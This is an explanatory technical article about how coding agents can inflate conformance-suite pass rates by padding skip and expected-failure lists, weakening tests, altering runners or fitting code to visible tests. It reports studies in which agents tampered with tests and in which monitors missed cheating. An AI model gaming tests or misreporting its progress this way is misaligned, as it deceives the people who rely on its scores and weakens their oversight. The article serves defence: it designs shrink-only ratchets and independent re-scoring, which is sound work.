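# Keeping expected-failure lists honest in long coding-agent runs: shrink-only rules, growth tracking and independent re-scoring

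## What skip and expected-failure lists do to a pass rate

An expected-failure list is a file that names the tests a software project allows to fail. Projects that implement a public standard often keep one, along with a skip list, which names tests the project does not run. Both lists change the pass rate the project reports, sometimes by a large amount. This has become a practical problem because developers now use coding agents (language-model programs that write, run and correct code on their own) to build or port whole systems against large public test suites. These runs can last hours or days, and the agent can often edit the lists as well as the code.

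Anyone who runs such an agent or judges its result has three main defences. The first is a ratchet, an automatically enforced rule that lets a list shrink but rejects any change that makes it grow. It compares each new version of the lists with the last accepted version, called the baseline. The second is a record of the lists over the whole run, which shows when and where entries were added. The third is re-scoring, which means running the untouched upstream suite (the tests as their maintainers publish them) with its original runner, on a machine the agent cannot write to. None of the three shows whether the agent has fitted its code to the tests it could see. To check that, an evaluator needs held-out tests, which cover the same behaviour but which the agent has never seen.

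### Suites, runners and lists

A conformance suite is a public set of tests that checks whether any implementation follows a given standard or protocol. The developer Simon Willison (2026), who collects cases in *11 posts tagged "conformance-suites"*, says the purpose is to keep separate implementations compatible. JavaScript's well-known suite, *Test262*, held over 50,000 test files in May 2025, each with one or more test cases, according to the front page maintained by TC39, the language's standards committee. A typical test runs a few lines of JavaScript and raises an error if the result departs from the specification.

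The suite is a collection of files, and a separate program called a runner selects the tests, executes them and reports the results. TC39 publishes instructions for how a runner must interpret a test file, and links to six runners that volunteers maintain for different platforms. An adapter is the code that connects an implementation to the upstream runner, for instance by starting the JavaScript engine on the right file and returning any error to the runner.

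The test runner skips tests on the skip list. It runs tests on the expected-failure list but does not count their failures against the run. A test that fails and is on neither list is an unexpected failure, and in many projects only unexpected failures make the run fail. An entry on the expected-failure list is stale if its test now passes.

### What an entry can do

Chromium's *Expectation Files*, documentation for the browser's developers, describes a format that puts both lists in one text file. Chromium uses these files for its graphics tests and its tests of Blink, the part of the browser that lays out web pages, because they give finer control than disabling a failing test. The entries generally work as follows, with small differences between test suites.

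| Entry | Does the test run? | What the runner does |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | yes | Expects the test to run without trouble; this is the default |
| Failure | yes | Treats a failure as a pass |
| Crash | yes | Treats a failure due to a crash as a pass |
| Timeout | yes | Treats a failure due to a timeout as a pass |
| Skip | no | Produces no result |
| RetryOnFailure | yes | Retries the test automatically, in suites that have retries off by default |
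| Slow | yes | Usually allows the test more time |

The RetryOnFailure entry is useful for flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others with the same code. The Failure entry has the largest effect on a score. A test with that entry can fail on every run for years, and the runner will treat each result as a pass.

An entry is one line. This one, from Chromium's documentation, covers a test on Windows machines with a debug build of the browser:

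```
crbug.com/1234 [ win debug ] foo.html [ Failure ]
```

The bug number at the front is optional, so a line with no stated reason is valid. The tags in the first brackets are also optional, and without them the entry applies on every machine. A test name may end in a wildcard, with `foo*` covering every test whose name begins with "foo", so a file can affect many more tests than it has lines. If several entries match one test, the entry with the longest name applies, regardless of the order in the file. A separate setting allows wildcards anywhere in a name, which Chromium acknowledges makes it harder for people to tell which entries apply to which tests.

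### A real list, and why honest projects keep one

Mozilla keeps a list of this kind for SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine in Firefox. The following lines come from different parts of a copy from September 2025:

```
slow script test262/built-ins/decodeURI/S15.1.3.1_A2.5_T1.js

skip-if(!this.hasOwnProperty("Atomics")) include test262/built-ins/Atomics/jstests.list

fails-if(!xulRuntime.shell) script test262/built-ins/Atomics/add/bad-range.js

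skip script test262/built-ins/Object/keys/order-after-define-property.js
```

The `slow` line marks a test that timed out on some builds. The `skip-if` line skips a whole directory of tests when the engine lacks the Atomics feature. Mozilla's `fails-if` line allows a test to fail in the browser but not in the engine's standalone shell, because the browser offers the tested feature only to web pages that request it in a particular way. The last line skips a test unconditionally.

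That last test is listed under a heading for SpiderMonkey bugs. The engine lists the properties of functions in the wrong order, a bug Mozilla knows about but nobody has fixed yet. The comment above another group of skips cites a bug report, with a note that it "probably doesn't cover all spec violations". An older list for V8, the engine in Chrome, also records unfinished work. It has a heading for missing features of the language's sixth edition, with links to bug reports above groups of entries marked FAIL.

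Other entries exist because some parts of a standard are optional or still proposals, not because work is unfinished. Test262 labels its tests by feature so that users of the suite can omit such tests more easily, according to a comment in Chromium's copy of the suite's feature list. WebKit, Safari's browser engine, has used these labels to skip all tests for some features, and keeps its expected failures in a separate file. A 2024 copy of that file records the exact error message for each test, so a maintainer can check whether the test still fails in the same way.

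Some skips reflect disagreements with the suite. Mozilla skips four tests because SpiderMonkey deliberately implements two legacy function properties differently. It skips two more because they require a syntax error for code that the engine has historically accepted for compatibility with the existing web. It lists other tests under a heading for invalid expectations, where one comment links to a discussion on Test262's own site. TC39 acknowledges that the suite may contain omissions and errors. A few tests break only because Mozilla's import script merges helper files that the tests need to keep separate.

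Honest lists also go out of date. An outdated skip is harder to spot than an outdated expected failure, because the runner never executes the skipped test and so can't detect that it would pass. In September 2024, the WebKit contributor Sosuke Suzuki removed skips for tests that the engine already passed (*[JSC] Remove outdated skip files from test262/config.yaml*, 2024). A later change, *Unreviewed, update test262 config and results* (Suzuki, 2025), added a skip for a calendar feature that was still an early proposal, stopped skipping a group of tests that TC39 had since updated, and removed some entries for tests that now passed.

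### The same code at 70%, 92.1%, 94% and 100%

An implementation that passes 35,000 tests in a suite of 50,000 has a pass rate of 70% when the skip and expected-failure lists are both empty. The other 15,000 tests fail.

Skip and expected-failure lists can raise the pass rate without any change to the implementation. If 12,000 of the failing tests go on the skip list, the runner executes 38,000 tests, of which 35,000 pass, and reports 92.1%. If the same 12,000 go on the expected-failure list instead, and the runner treats their failures as passes, it counts 47,000 passes out of 50,000 and reports 94%. If all 15,000 failing tests go on the expected-failure list, no unexpected failures remain and the run is green.

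| What the lists hold | Calculation | Reported pass rate | Fixed-denominator pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35,000 / 50,000 | 70% | 70% |
| 12,000 failing tests as skips | 35,000 / 38,000 | 92.1% | 70% |
| 12,000 failing tests as expected failures | 47,000 / 50,000 | 94% | 70% |
| All 15,000 failing tests as expected failures | 50,000 / 50,000 | 100% | 70% |

The reported pass rate is the one the project's own runner prints after applying its skip and expected-failure lists. The fixed-denominator pass rate is the number of tests passed divided by the number of all tests in the pinned upstream suite, including those on the lists. "Pinned" means that everyone has agreed on one published version of the suite, so the total number of tests stays the same.

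In symbols, let *N* be the number of tests in the suite and *P* the number that pass. Let *S* be the number of failing tests on the skip list and *E* the number of failing tests on the expected-failure list, with no test on both. Then:

- reported pass rate = (*P* + *E*) / (*N* − *S*)
- fixed-denominator pass rate = *P* / *N*

The second formula uses neither *S* nor *E*. The first holds only for a runner that counts expected failures as passes. Some runners instead leave them out of the count, which gives the same pass rate as skipping them, 92.1% in the example. For a given number of listed tests, counting them as passes gives a higher rate than leaving them out, until the lists cover every failing test and both methods give 100%.

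Published pass rates can be hard to interpret when it's unclear whether they count skipped tests. Moddable's *XS Conformance* reports that XS, a JavaScript engine, passes 98.88% of the language tests and 88.94% of the tests for built-in functions on macOS. The XS test runner skips tests for proposals that the engine does not yet implement. Moddable publishes the list of skipped features alongside the results, which is good practice, but the percentages alone don't show whether the skipped tests are in the denominator, and a comparison with another engine depends on that.

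With a fixed denominator, even an honestly scored project may never reach 100%. If 1,500 of the 50,000 tests contain mistakes or cover optional features that the project will not build, the best possible score is 97%. A reader who doesn't know this will assume the missing three points are bugs. The fixed-denominator rate is still better for comparing two versions of the same code, because it changes only when the number of passing tests changes.

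### When the author is an agent

People who maintain these lists by hand usually have little to gain from padding them. The maintainers of a JavaScript engine, for example, want to know what is broken, and their colleagues can ask about an odd-looking entry.

Suppose instead that an agent writes the code, has been told to raise the pass rate, and can edit the lists because they are in its repository. In the example, repairing one failing test raises the reported pass rate by 1/50,000. Adding that test to the expected-failure list raises it by the same amount, and skipping the test raises it by about 0.7 times as much when the lists are empty. The repair might take the agent an hour, while a list entry takes one line, and a single wildcard entry can cover a whole directory of tests.

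This can happen without the agent intending to cheat. An agent might try to fix a test, give up, and list it with a sensible comment and a note to return later. Mozilla's engineers do much the same. The entry could be correct, since some tests are faulty and some features are out of scope. But the agent has no one to disagree with it, and over several days it can make the same judgement thousands of times. The test runner applies well-founded and baseless entries in the same way, so it doesn't catch the bad ones.

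How much of the agents' work a person sees varies. Willison describes several projects from 2026 that relied on existing test suites. Andreas Kling ported part of the Ladybird browser's JavaScript engine to Rust in about two weeks, producing about 25,000 lines. He decided himself what to port and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside the browser, took 11 days and added more than a million lines. He spent most of those days monitoring the agents' workflows and reading outputs for problems. At Cursor, which makes a code editor, Wilson Lin ran hundreds of agents at once for close to a week on a new web browser, and they wrote over a million lines.

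Kling would probably have noticed several hundred new entries in a skip list, but they are easy to miss in a change of a million lines. Willison reports no padded lists in any of these projects, so they are evidence of how hard such runs are to review, not of how often agents abuse the lists. In Cursor's setup, another agent judged at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. If such a judge relies on the reported pass rate, padding can end the work early as well as inflate the result.

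The lists can also hide regressions. Suppose a suite has 50,000 tests, of which 35,000 pass and 12,000 are on the expected-failure list. The runner counts both groups as passing and reports 94%. A careless rewrite then breaks 2,000 passing tests, and the agent adds them to the list. The runner still reports 94%, because the 33,000 passing tests and 14,000 listed failures still add up to 47,000, but the fixed-denominator pass rate has fallen from 70% to 66%. An agent that can also edit the runner or the tests can keep the reported rate at 94% without changing either list.

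## Ways an agent can raise the score without better code

The table below lists eight ways an agent can raise the reported pass rate, or keep it high, without improving the implementation. They can change the numerator (the tests counted as passed), the denominator (all the tests counted) or the meaning of a pass (what the code must do to pass a test).

| | Move | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adding tests to the skip list | The denominator, which shrinks |
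| 2 | Adding tests to the expected-failure list | The numerator if the runner counts listed failures as passes, or the denominator if it leaves them out |
| 3 | Widening an entry so that it covers more tests | The same as adding those tests to that list |
| 4 | Deleting tests, or narrowing which tests the runner finds | The denominator, which shrinks |
| 5 | Weakening a test or its expected output | The meaning of a pass, and through it the numerator |
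| 6 | Changing the runner or its reporting | Any of the three |
| 7 | Starting the run with an inflated list | The numerator or the denominator, before anyone has made a first comparison |
| 8 | Writing code fitted to the known tests | The numerator, and the meaning of a pass |

Move 8 differs from the rest because the tests really do pass, so the fixed-denominator pass rate rises along with the reported one.

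### Honest versions of the same edits

All eight moves have an innocent version, so the edit alone doesn't show that an agent cheated.

Skipping a test (move 1) is reasonable if the test is wrong or cannot apply. *Known failure list for test262-other-fastverify-x64-int*, from a project that runs Test262, excludes tests that assume China's clocks were 8 hours and 5 minutes ahead of universal time from 1900 to 1927. The maintainers explain that the true figure was 8 hours, 5 minutes and 43 seconds.

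Allowing a test to fail (move 2) is honest if somebody has found out why it fails. In *Changeset 269737*, Yusuke Suzuki (2020) upgraded WebKit's copy of Test262 and changed the expected-failure file in the same step. He attributed one failing test to a bug in Test262 and linked to where TC39 was tracking it. An upgrade like this can lengthen a list even if nobody has changed the implementation.

A maintainer might widen an entry (move 3) just to tidy the list, replacing two hundred lines for one missing feature with a wildcard for its directory. The file gets shorter, but the wildcard also covers any passing tests in that directory and any tests the suite adds there later. A rewritten entry may also be no wider than before. One change to V8's list, on Chromium's code-review site, altered the paths of several entries without changing the tests or their expected results.

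Developers delete tests (move 4) when they remove the feature they test, and they run part of a suite while working because the whole suite takes too long. People may delete tests more often than agents do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in which agents more often added tests and people more often modified or deleted existing ones. In a port, though, there is little honest reason to delete upstream tests, because the suite belongs to somebody else. Running a subset does no harm unless someone reports its pass rate as the full suite's.

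Changing an expected output (move 5) is correct if the developers meant to change the behaviour. In one case from *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents maintain tests, a code change broke three tests, and three agent setups all updated the expected HTML correctly. None of the setups updated another test that was out of date but still passed. In a conformance suite, the upstream maintainers decide the correct output, so an agent has far fewer grounds for changing it.

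An agent can have honest reasons to change the runner (move 6), such as allowing more time on a slow machine, making the log more readable or repairing the adapter, but these changes can still affect the result. For example, a longer time limit turns some timeouts into passes, which makes the new pass rate hard to compare with the old one.

A long starting list (move 7) is normal for a new port, which may fail almost every test on its first day. The list is inflated if it also names tests that the code already passes. This can happen by accident, for instance if somebody generates the list from a run in which a missing library made thousands of tests fail. In the earlier suite of 50,000 tests, 35,000 pass and 15,000 fail. If the expected-failure list starts with those 15,000 failures plus 5,000 passing tests, the agent can later break the 5,000 without making the list grow. A runner that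 tolerates passes from listed tests would report 100% before and after, while the fixed-denominator pass rate would fall from 70% to 60%.

Fitting code to known tests (move 8) is hard to separate from ordinary work, because developers use failing tests in a conformance suite to find missing rules. It is dishonest to handle only the values that appear in the test instead of implementing the general rule. However, some narrow code is correct, such as a branch for a bug that occurs on only one operating system.

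### How often agents alter tests and runners

The evidence on agents comes mostly from short, separate tasks. None of the studies below tracked an expected-failure list over a run of several days, so their figures cover either related behaviour, such as adding skip markers to test files, or cheating in general.

Counting edits to test files would be a misleading way to detect score inflation. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of commits (saved changes) by coding agents added or modified test files, against 13% of other commits. Most of the agents' test edits are presumably routine, so somebody has to judge them individually to find those that raise the score without improving the code.

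Kim, Shi and colleagues did this in *FrogNano* (2026) for a small coding agent they trained at Microsoft Research. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. The agent receives a description of the problem and the project's code, and hidden tests check whether it succeeded. Four categories in the researchers' detector cover changes to tests or to how the tests run.

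| Code | What counts | What does not count | Nearest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| RH6 | Removing or relaxing a check in a test file that the grader will replace | Changing a check to match what the correct fix does | 5 |
| RH7 | Removing or relaxing a check in a test file that the grader leaves alone | Changing a check to match what the correct fix does | 5 |
| RH10 | Adding a skip or expected-failure marker to an existing test | Markers in the agent's own scratch tests | 1 and 2 |
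| RH11 | Altering which tests run, how the runner collects them or how their checks behave | Log settings, and configuration that came with the test environment | 4 and 6 |

RH10 comes closest to padding a list. The marker sits inside a test file, but it does the same job as a list entry.

The detector first used simple rules to search the agent's commands and edits, which flagged 546 of 2,499 attempts. Language-model judges then reviewed the flagged attempts, with instructions to discard false alarms. The published totals differ. An appendix gives 31 confirmed cases, about 1.2% of all attempts, while the main text gives 2.5% and a figure caption gives 3.07%. All three cover every kind of cheating the detector looks for, including reading a fix that the agent was not supposed to see. Inserted markers therefore account for at most about 3% of attempts, and probably far less, because most confirmed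 cases are weakened tests of the RH6 kind.

Some of those cases are debatable too. In about five RH6 judgements, the agent had changed a check to match its own fix, which was sincere but different from the official one. False alarms can also arise when a reviewer doesn't know the starting state. For one project, about 200 of 220 submitted patches contained identical configuration changes that had come with the test environment, and such a reviewer could have blamed the agent for them.

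Kim and colleagues report that none of the final model's attempts to cheat succeeded. The grader restored its own copies of the test files before scoring, so weakening the tests did not raise the score. An appendix does label one attempt an effective hack, but the detector had flagged it for access to the published fix, not for changes to tests.

Wang, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, found higher rates in a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, using an automated review of its attempts at training tasks built from real pull requests. Of all attempts, 59.99% succeeded. Three of the behaviours they counted match moves in the table of eight.

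| Behaviour | What it includes | Share of attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-oracle tampering | Changes to tests, checks, expected outputs or skips | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Evaluation-harness tampering | Changes to the runner's configuration, time limits, retries or choice of tests | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Visible-test overfitting | Code specialised to tests the agent can see | 30.00% | 51.62% |

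These percentages don't isolate expected-failure lists either, because skips share a class with weakened checks, and the harness class also includes changes to the versions of supporting software. The classes can also include innocent work. As an example of test-oracle tampering, the researchers describe an agent that recalled an instruction not to change the tests, then wrote a new test file to reproduce a bug in Django, a web framework. They acknowledge that the agent may have meant the file only to reproduce the bug, but they worry that it could affect the evaluation if it stayed in the project.

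Wang and colleagues give an example of harness tampering that involves skip markers. An agent working on the web browser qutebrowser read the code that decides which end-to-end tests to skip. It then planned a new marker to skip tests on versions of Qt, the toolkit the browser is built on, where one feature did not work. This is much the same as Mozilla's skip for engines without Atomics if the feature really is missing in those versions, but the marker would hide a failure if it isn't. Wang and colleagues warn that reviewers must tell tampering apart from legitimate compatibility rules, and it isn't possible to tell which this was from the agent's reasoning alone.

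All three behaviours were correlated with a lower success rate. The researchers take this as a sign that their precautions had removed some of the advantage of tampering. Alternatively, agents may tamper more on problems they are already failing to solve, and the correlation can't distinguish between the two explanations. Tampering might give a larger advantage in a port that relies on its own runner.

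The paper also reports a much higher average "hack rate" of 37.76% on three benchmarks before the team added a monitor during training. The monitor looked for behaviour such as searching for the published fix, so the rate does not measure how often agents pad expected-failure lists or weaken tests.

### When the instructions forbid editing tests

Intent is easier to judge when an agent has no honest way to pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered existing coding tasks so that the tests contradicted the written description. "One-off" tasks changed a single expected value, and "conflicting" tasks added a check that clashed with an existing one. The researchers told agents to follow the description and not to modify the tests, but left the test files editable. An agent that obeyed would fail, so they counted every pass as cheating.

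On 349 tasks adapted from SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. On a second set of shorter programming problems, it cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off versions. When Anthropic's Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder cheated on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, they modified the tests in more than 79% of attempts (move 5). GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used a wider range of methods on these tasks, including code that recognised a particular test (move 8).

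These figures measure cheating in general, by 2025 models, on tasks that nobody could pass honestly. They don't predict how often an agent will cheat on a conformance suite, where most tests are correct. But a large suite has some faulty tests and some beyond the agent's ability, and those may well be the ones left at the end of a long run.

Stricter prompts reduced cheating much more on the shorter problems than on the SWE-bench tasks. Every prompt forbade changes to the tests, and the strictest also told the model to stop and explain any flawed test. On the shorter problems, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting tasks with the loosest prompt and 1% with the strictest. On the SWE-bench tasks, the rate fell from 66% to 54%.

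Giving agents an honest alternative to cheating worked better. When Zhong and colleagues let agents abandon a task and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. An expected-failure list can offer a similar alternative by letting an agent record that a test is faulty and move on, but a ban on all new entries would remove that option.

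The researchers also tried making the test files read-only, which stopped agents from changing the tests and preserved their performance on the original tasks. This was particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. However, agents could still write code fitted to the tests. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but made the agents' honest work worse.

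Human or automated review of the agent's explanations can miss cheating. Language-model monitors caught between 42% and 65% of the cheating attempts on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case, a monitor accepted an agent's claim that it was preserving backward compatibility, although the task was to stop using the old option names. An agent that pads an expected-failure list can write equally plausible comments to justify the added entries.

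Repeated feedback also increased cheating slightly. When agents could submit several times and see which tests had failed, the average cheating rate across models on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%. The experiment allowed at most 10 submissions, whereas an agent working on a port may see the same failures hundreds of times.

Cheating can be rare in more ordinary conditions. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent setups on small coding tasks, each with a correct solution, a shortcut that looked finished and a hidden check. In 12 runs, most setups never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI did so twice. The tasks were short and each began with a one-line instruction, so they put far less pressure on the agent than days of work towards a target pass rate.

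In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) found that a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, also cheated in the ImpossibleBench setting, on 27% of the altered versions of the shorter problems. When they added a set of principles against cheating to the prompt, the rate fell to 2%. They expect such prompts to work less well over long runs, because the software condenses earlier text to save space and several agents may receive contradictory instructions. An instruction never to add to the skip list would have the same weakness.

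## Writing a rule that only lets the lists shrink

A ratchet takes the ban on new entries out of the prompt and puts it into a check, so it doesn't matter whether the agent still remembers its instructions. The check runs whenever the agent proposes a merge, the step that brings its work into the project's main version. Setting this up takes four steps:

1. Fix the exact version of the upstream suite and its runner.
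2. Run the whole suite on the starting code, with a trusted runner and empty lists, and record the result of every test.
3. Store the failures as the baseline, in a place the agent cannot write to.
4. Compare every proposed merge with the baseline, and update the baseline only after an accepted merge.

### Fixing the version and measuring the start

An upgrade to the test tool can change which tests fail, so the developers of the web framework Plain pin the version they use to test plain-mcp. This is their implementation of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. According to Plain's *MCP Conformance Testing*, the tests for the newest protocol version exist only in alpha releases of the test tool. Plain's script names one exact alpha, rather than the label for the latest one, so that anyone can reproduce a run.

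Another MCP project also checks that it has the right file. Its script, shown in *Conformance evidence* on the package site Hex, downloads the runner as an archive and calculates the archive's SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint of its contents. It then compares the hash with a recorded value, and the two won't match if somebody has altered the archive.

This project ran the tool without an expected-failure list, which is the right way to take a first measurement, but the headline result left out some scenarios (groups of related checks). The run for the 2026 version of the protocol covered 50 scenarios, of which only 37 counted towards the score. All 37 passed, and the command reported success. Of the 13 unscored scenarios, 4 passed and 9 failed. The nine failures all concern an extension that the project has switched off, so they may not be bugs, but the pass rate across all 50 scenarios is 82%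 (41 passes). A baseline should therefore come from the individual results, not the runner's overall result.

Somebody should review the starting failures before storing them. Thousands of failures with the same error message usually point to a fault in the setup, like the missing library in the earlier example. A few tests may also hang or crash the runner, and a person has to add those to the starting skip list.

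That starting skip list should be as short as possible, because skipped tests don't run and so can't show whether they would pass. In *How and why I use pytest's xfail*, Ganssle (2021) skips tests that aren't supposed to work, such as Windows-only tests on another system, and marks tests as expected failures if they should pass but don't yet. By that standard, almost every failure in a new port belongs on the expected-failure list.

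### Where to keep the baseline

The agent needs read access to the baseline to know which failures count against it, but only the merge check should have write access. Keeping the baseline in a separate repository that only the check's account can write to works well. The MCP tool takes its list's location as a command-line option, so a merge check can point the tool to a protected copy and ignore the one in the agent's working directory.

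If the baseline has to live in the same repository as the code, the check must read it from the main branch as it stood before the merge, and the agent must not be able to push to that branch directly. Sextant, a tool that grades pull requests, similarly lets pull request runs read the stored baseline but not write it, and saves a new one only on a push to the main branch (Sextant, *Baseline cache*). This restriction is meant to keep pull requests from overwriting each other's baseline, but it also stops an agent from replacing the baseline in its own pull request.

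A project can also avoid storing a file by recomputing the old failures for each comparison. In the GitHub discussion of *feat: Introduce baseline system to suppress existing errors*, a developer recommended a tool that does this because it leaves no file to maintain. Another participant objected that users can't see the existing problems and so can't work through them. That objection seems to me only partly right for a long agent run, where the bigger problem is running a large test suite twice for every merge.

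The check's settings need the same protection as the baseline. Bernstein's *Coverage ratchet* describes a check on test coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests execute. Its baseline can change only through a pull request, because the project protects its main branch. But the check is advisory. One setting lets the workflow continue after an error, and the project doesn't require the check for a merge, so a drop in coverage never blocks anything. That may suit a team of people who read the warnings. For an agent, the check has to be required, and the agent must not be able to edit the file that makes it required.

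### Four outcomes and the gap they leave

The MCP tool already does much of the comparison. A project lists its known failures in a text file, and the tool returns an exit code, a number that signals success (0) or failure (anything else). Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework* (2025) gives four possible outcomes:

| Scenario | On the list? | Exit code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
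| Fails | yes | 0 | Expected failure |
| Fails | no | 1 | Unexpected failure |
| Passes | yes | 1 | Stale entry, which somebody must remove |
| Passes | no | 0 | Normal pass |

Many test runners allow a test on the expected-failure list to pass, but Plain's runner treats that as an error. When Plain's developers add a feature, their run fails until they delete the entries for the tests that now pass.

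The table doesn't stop anyone from adding an entry, though. Suppose an agent breaks the scenario `tools-list` and adds that name to the file. The scenario fails, but the exit code is 0 because the scenario is on the list. The tool compares the list with the current run's results and has no access to the previous list. A merge check must therefore compare the new lists with the baseline separately.

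### The rule in sets

Let `F_old` and `K_old` be the expected-failure list and the skip list in the baseline, and `F_new` and `K_new` the lists in the proposed merge. Each is a set of names of individual tests. The check accepts the merge only if all of these hold:

- `F_new` = the set of tests that ran and failed
- `F_new ⊆ F_old`
- `K_new ⊆ K_old`

The symbol ⊆ means "is a subset of", so every test on the new list (`K_new`) must already be on the old one. The check must also confirm that the runner executed every test outside `K_new`.

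Under these conditions, a test that passes at one accepted merge also passes at every later one. If a test *t* passed at the last accepted merge, it ran, so it is not in `K_old`. It is not in `F_old` either, because `F_old` contains only tests that failed. The new lists are subsets of the old ones, so *t* is in neither `K_new` nor `F_new`. Since *t* is not in `K_new`, the runner must execute it, and since every failing test must be in `F_new`, *t* must pass. The same argument applies to every later accepted merge.

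The fixed-denominator pass rate therefore can't fall between accepted merges, if skipped tests count as not passed. The proof assumes that the suite doesn't change and that each test always gives the same result on the same code, so suite updates and flaky tests need their own procedure.

The proof depends on rejecting stale entries. Suppose the agent repairs t3 but leaves it on the list, then breaks it again two days later. The list hasn't grown, so a check for growth alone would accept both merges, and the repair would be lost. The same condition rejects the padded starting list from the earlier example, because its 5,000 extra entries are all stale at the first comparison.

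In Python-like pseudocode, where `<=` between two sets means "is a subset of", the check looks like this:

```
old = load_baseline()                    # the agent cannot write here
new = expand(proposed_lists, all_tests)  # wildcards become test names

if not new.skip <= old.skip:          reject("skip list grew")
if not new.expected <= old.expected:  reject("expected-failure list grew")

to_run  = all_tests - new.skip
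results = trusted_run(code, to_run)      # pinned suite and runner
failed  = {t for t in results if results[t] != "pass"}

if set(results) != to_run:            reject("some tests did not run")
if new.expected != failed:            reject("list does not match results")

merge(code)
save_baseline(new)
```

The subset comparisons come first because they take almost no time, while the suite may take an hour. Crashes and timeouts count as failures.

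Only one expected-failure list can satisfy the check for a given set of results, so the agent doesn't need to write it. The check can run the tests, reject the merge if any failure is missing from the existing list, and otherwise save the failures as the new list. The agent then submits only code, and nobody has to delete stale entries by hand.

### Why a count is weaker than a list of names

A simpler rule would record only how many tests fail and reject any increase. Suppose a suite has ten tests, t1 to t10, and the old expected-failure list contains t3, t5, t7 and t9. The agent fixes t3 and t5 but breaks t1.

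| | Old | New |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-failure list | t3, t5, t7, t9 | t1, t7, t9 |
| Number of entries | 4 | 3 |
| Tests passed | 6 | 7 |

A count accepts this merge, because the list is shorter. The set rule rejects it, because t1 was not on the old list.

The count has some merit here, since the pass rate did rise from 60% to 70%, but the ten tests may matter very unequally. If t1 tests ordinary addition, and t3 and t5 test obscure date formats, the new code is worse for almost everyone. Over a long run, an agent could make many such exchanges, giving up old behaviour for whatever is easiest to gain. The set rule makes the agent repair t1 before it can merge the other two repairs, so they are delayed but not lost.

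People who build linters, programs that search source code for likely mistakes, have argued about the same choice. In the GitHub discussion about the JavaScript linter ESLint, a reviewer pointed out that a developer can remove one violation and add another without changing the count, and he preferred to record each violation's line and column. The creator of PHPStan, a similar tool for PHP, replied that line numbers go out of date very quickly, and that an error that disappears from one place in a file and appears in another has most likely just moved.

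His argument is persuasive for linters, but it doesn't apply to conformance suites. A linter violation has no name, and its position changes whenever somebody adds a line above it, whereas a test in a pinned suite keeps its name however much the agent rewrites the implementation. A list of test names is therefore little harder to maintain than a count, and it closes the gap that the reviewer found.

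### Moving an entry to the skip list

Each list needs its own check. If the check covered only the expected-failure list, the agent could break t1 and add it to the skip list. The runner would then not execute t1, so the expected-failure list would still match the results.

A rule that only stops the combined total of the two lists from growing would keep the agent from skipping t1, but it would still let the agent move t7 from the expected-failure list to the skip list. The agent may have a decent reason for the move, such as saving time on a slow test, and no passing test disappears at that moment. But t7 no longer runs, so if a change elsewhere in the code happens to repair it, the check can't detect the stale entry and protect the repair. Ganssle values expected failures because they catch bugs that somebody has fixed by accident. With t7 on the skip list, the agent could fix it and break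 it again without anyone knowing. If the agent moved every expected failure this way, the check could no longer lock in progress on any of those tests.

Moving a test the other way, from skipped to expected-failure, is harmless and useful because the test now runs. If the test fails, the strict rule still rejects the move because it adds a test to the expected-failure list. A project can allow it by changing the middle condition to `F_new ⊆ F_old ∪ K_old`, where ∪ combines the two sets. The proof still holds because a test that used to pass was on neither list.

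A test runner's labels don't always show whether a test ran. In pytest, a test runner for Python, the marker for an expected failure is `xfail`. pytest's *How to use skip and xfail to deal with tests* explains that adding `run=False` to the marker makes pytest report the test as an expected failure without running it. Calling `pytest.xfail()` inside a test produces the same label and skips the rest of the test. The `--runxfail` option makes pytest ignore both the markers and the calls, so a merge check can use it to get the underlying results.

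### Entries that cover more than one test

The set rule works only if each entry stands for one result. Plain's documentation of its MCP tests describes two kinds of entry:

| Entry | What it exempts | When it becomes stale |
|---|---|---|
| `scenario` | Every check in the scenario | When the whole scenario passes |
| `scenario:check-id` | One check | When that check passes |

A scenario might have three checks, a, b and c, of which only c passes. If the list contains just the scenario's name, the agent can break c without causing an unexpected failure, because the scenario was already failing and the list hasn't changed. If the list has separate entries for a and b instead, the failure of c is unexpected.

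Plain's own list shows why people still use the wide form. The copy for version 0.154.0 lists 15 scenarios, all by their bare names, with comments that explain which missing feature each group belongs to. Twelve of them concern one feature, which lets a tool pause and ask the user's application for more input. Naming each check separately for a feature nobody has built would make the list longer without adding information. Plain advises switching to the narrow form as soon as a scenario passes some of its checks, but the tool doesn't report a wide entry as stale at that point, so somebody has to notice the passing checks.

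A merge check can detect this if it expands every entry into the individual results it covers before comparing them. The bare scenario name above then becomes the set {a, b, c}. Only a and b failed, so the list doesn't match the results, and the check rejects it until the agent names a and b separately. The same expansion works for directory wildcards like those in Chromium's files. In Test262, where one file can hold several test cases, entries should name cases rather than files if the runner reports the cases separately.

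Even an entry for a single test can hide a problem, because the test may fail for a different reason than expected. Ganssle gives the example of a function that crashes on negative numbers and a test that should expose the bug but contains a misspelt variable name, so it fails both before and after the bug is fixed. In pytest, a developer can specify the kind of error the test must raise, which would have caught this mistake, though Ganssle calls the method a blunt instrument.

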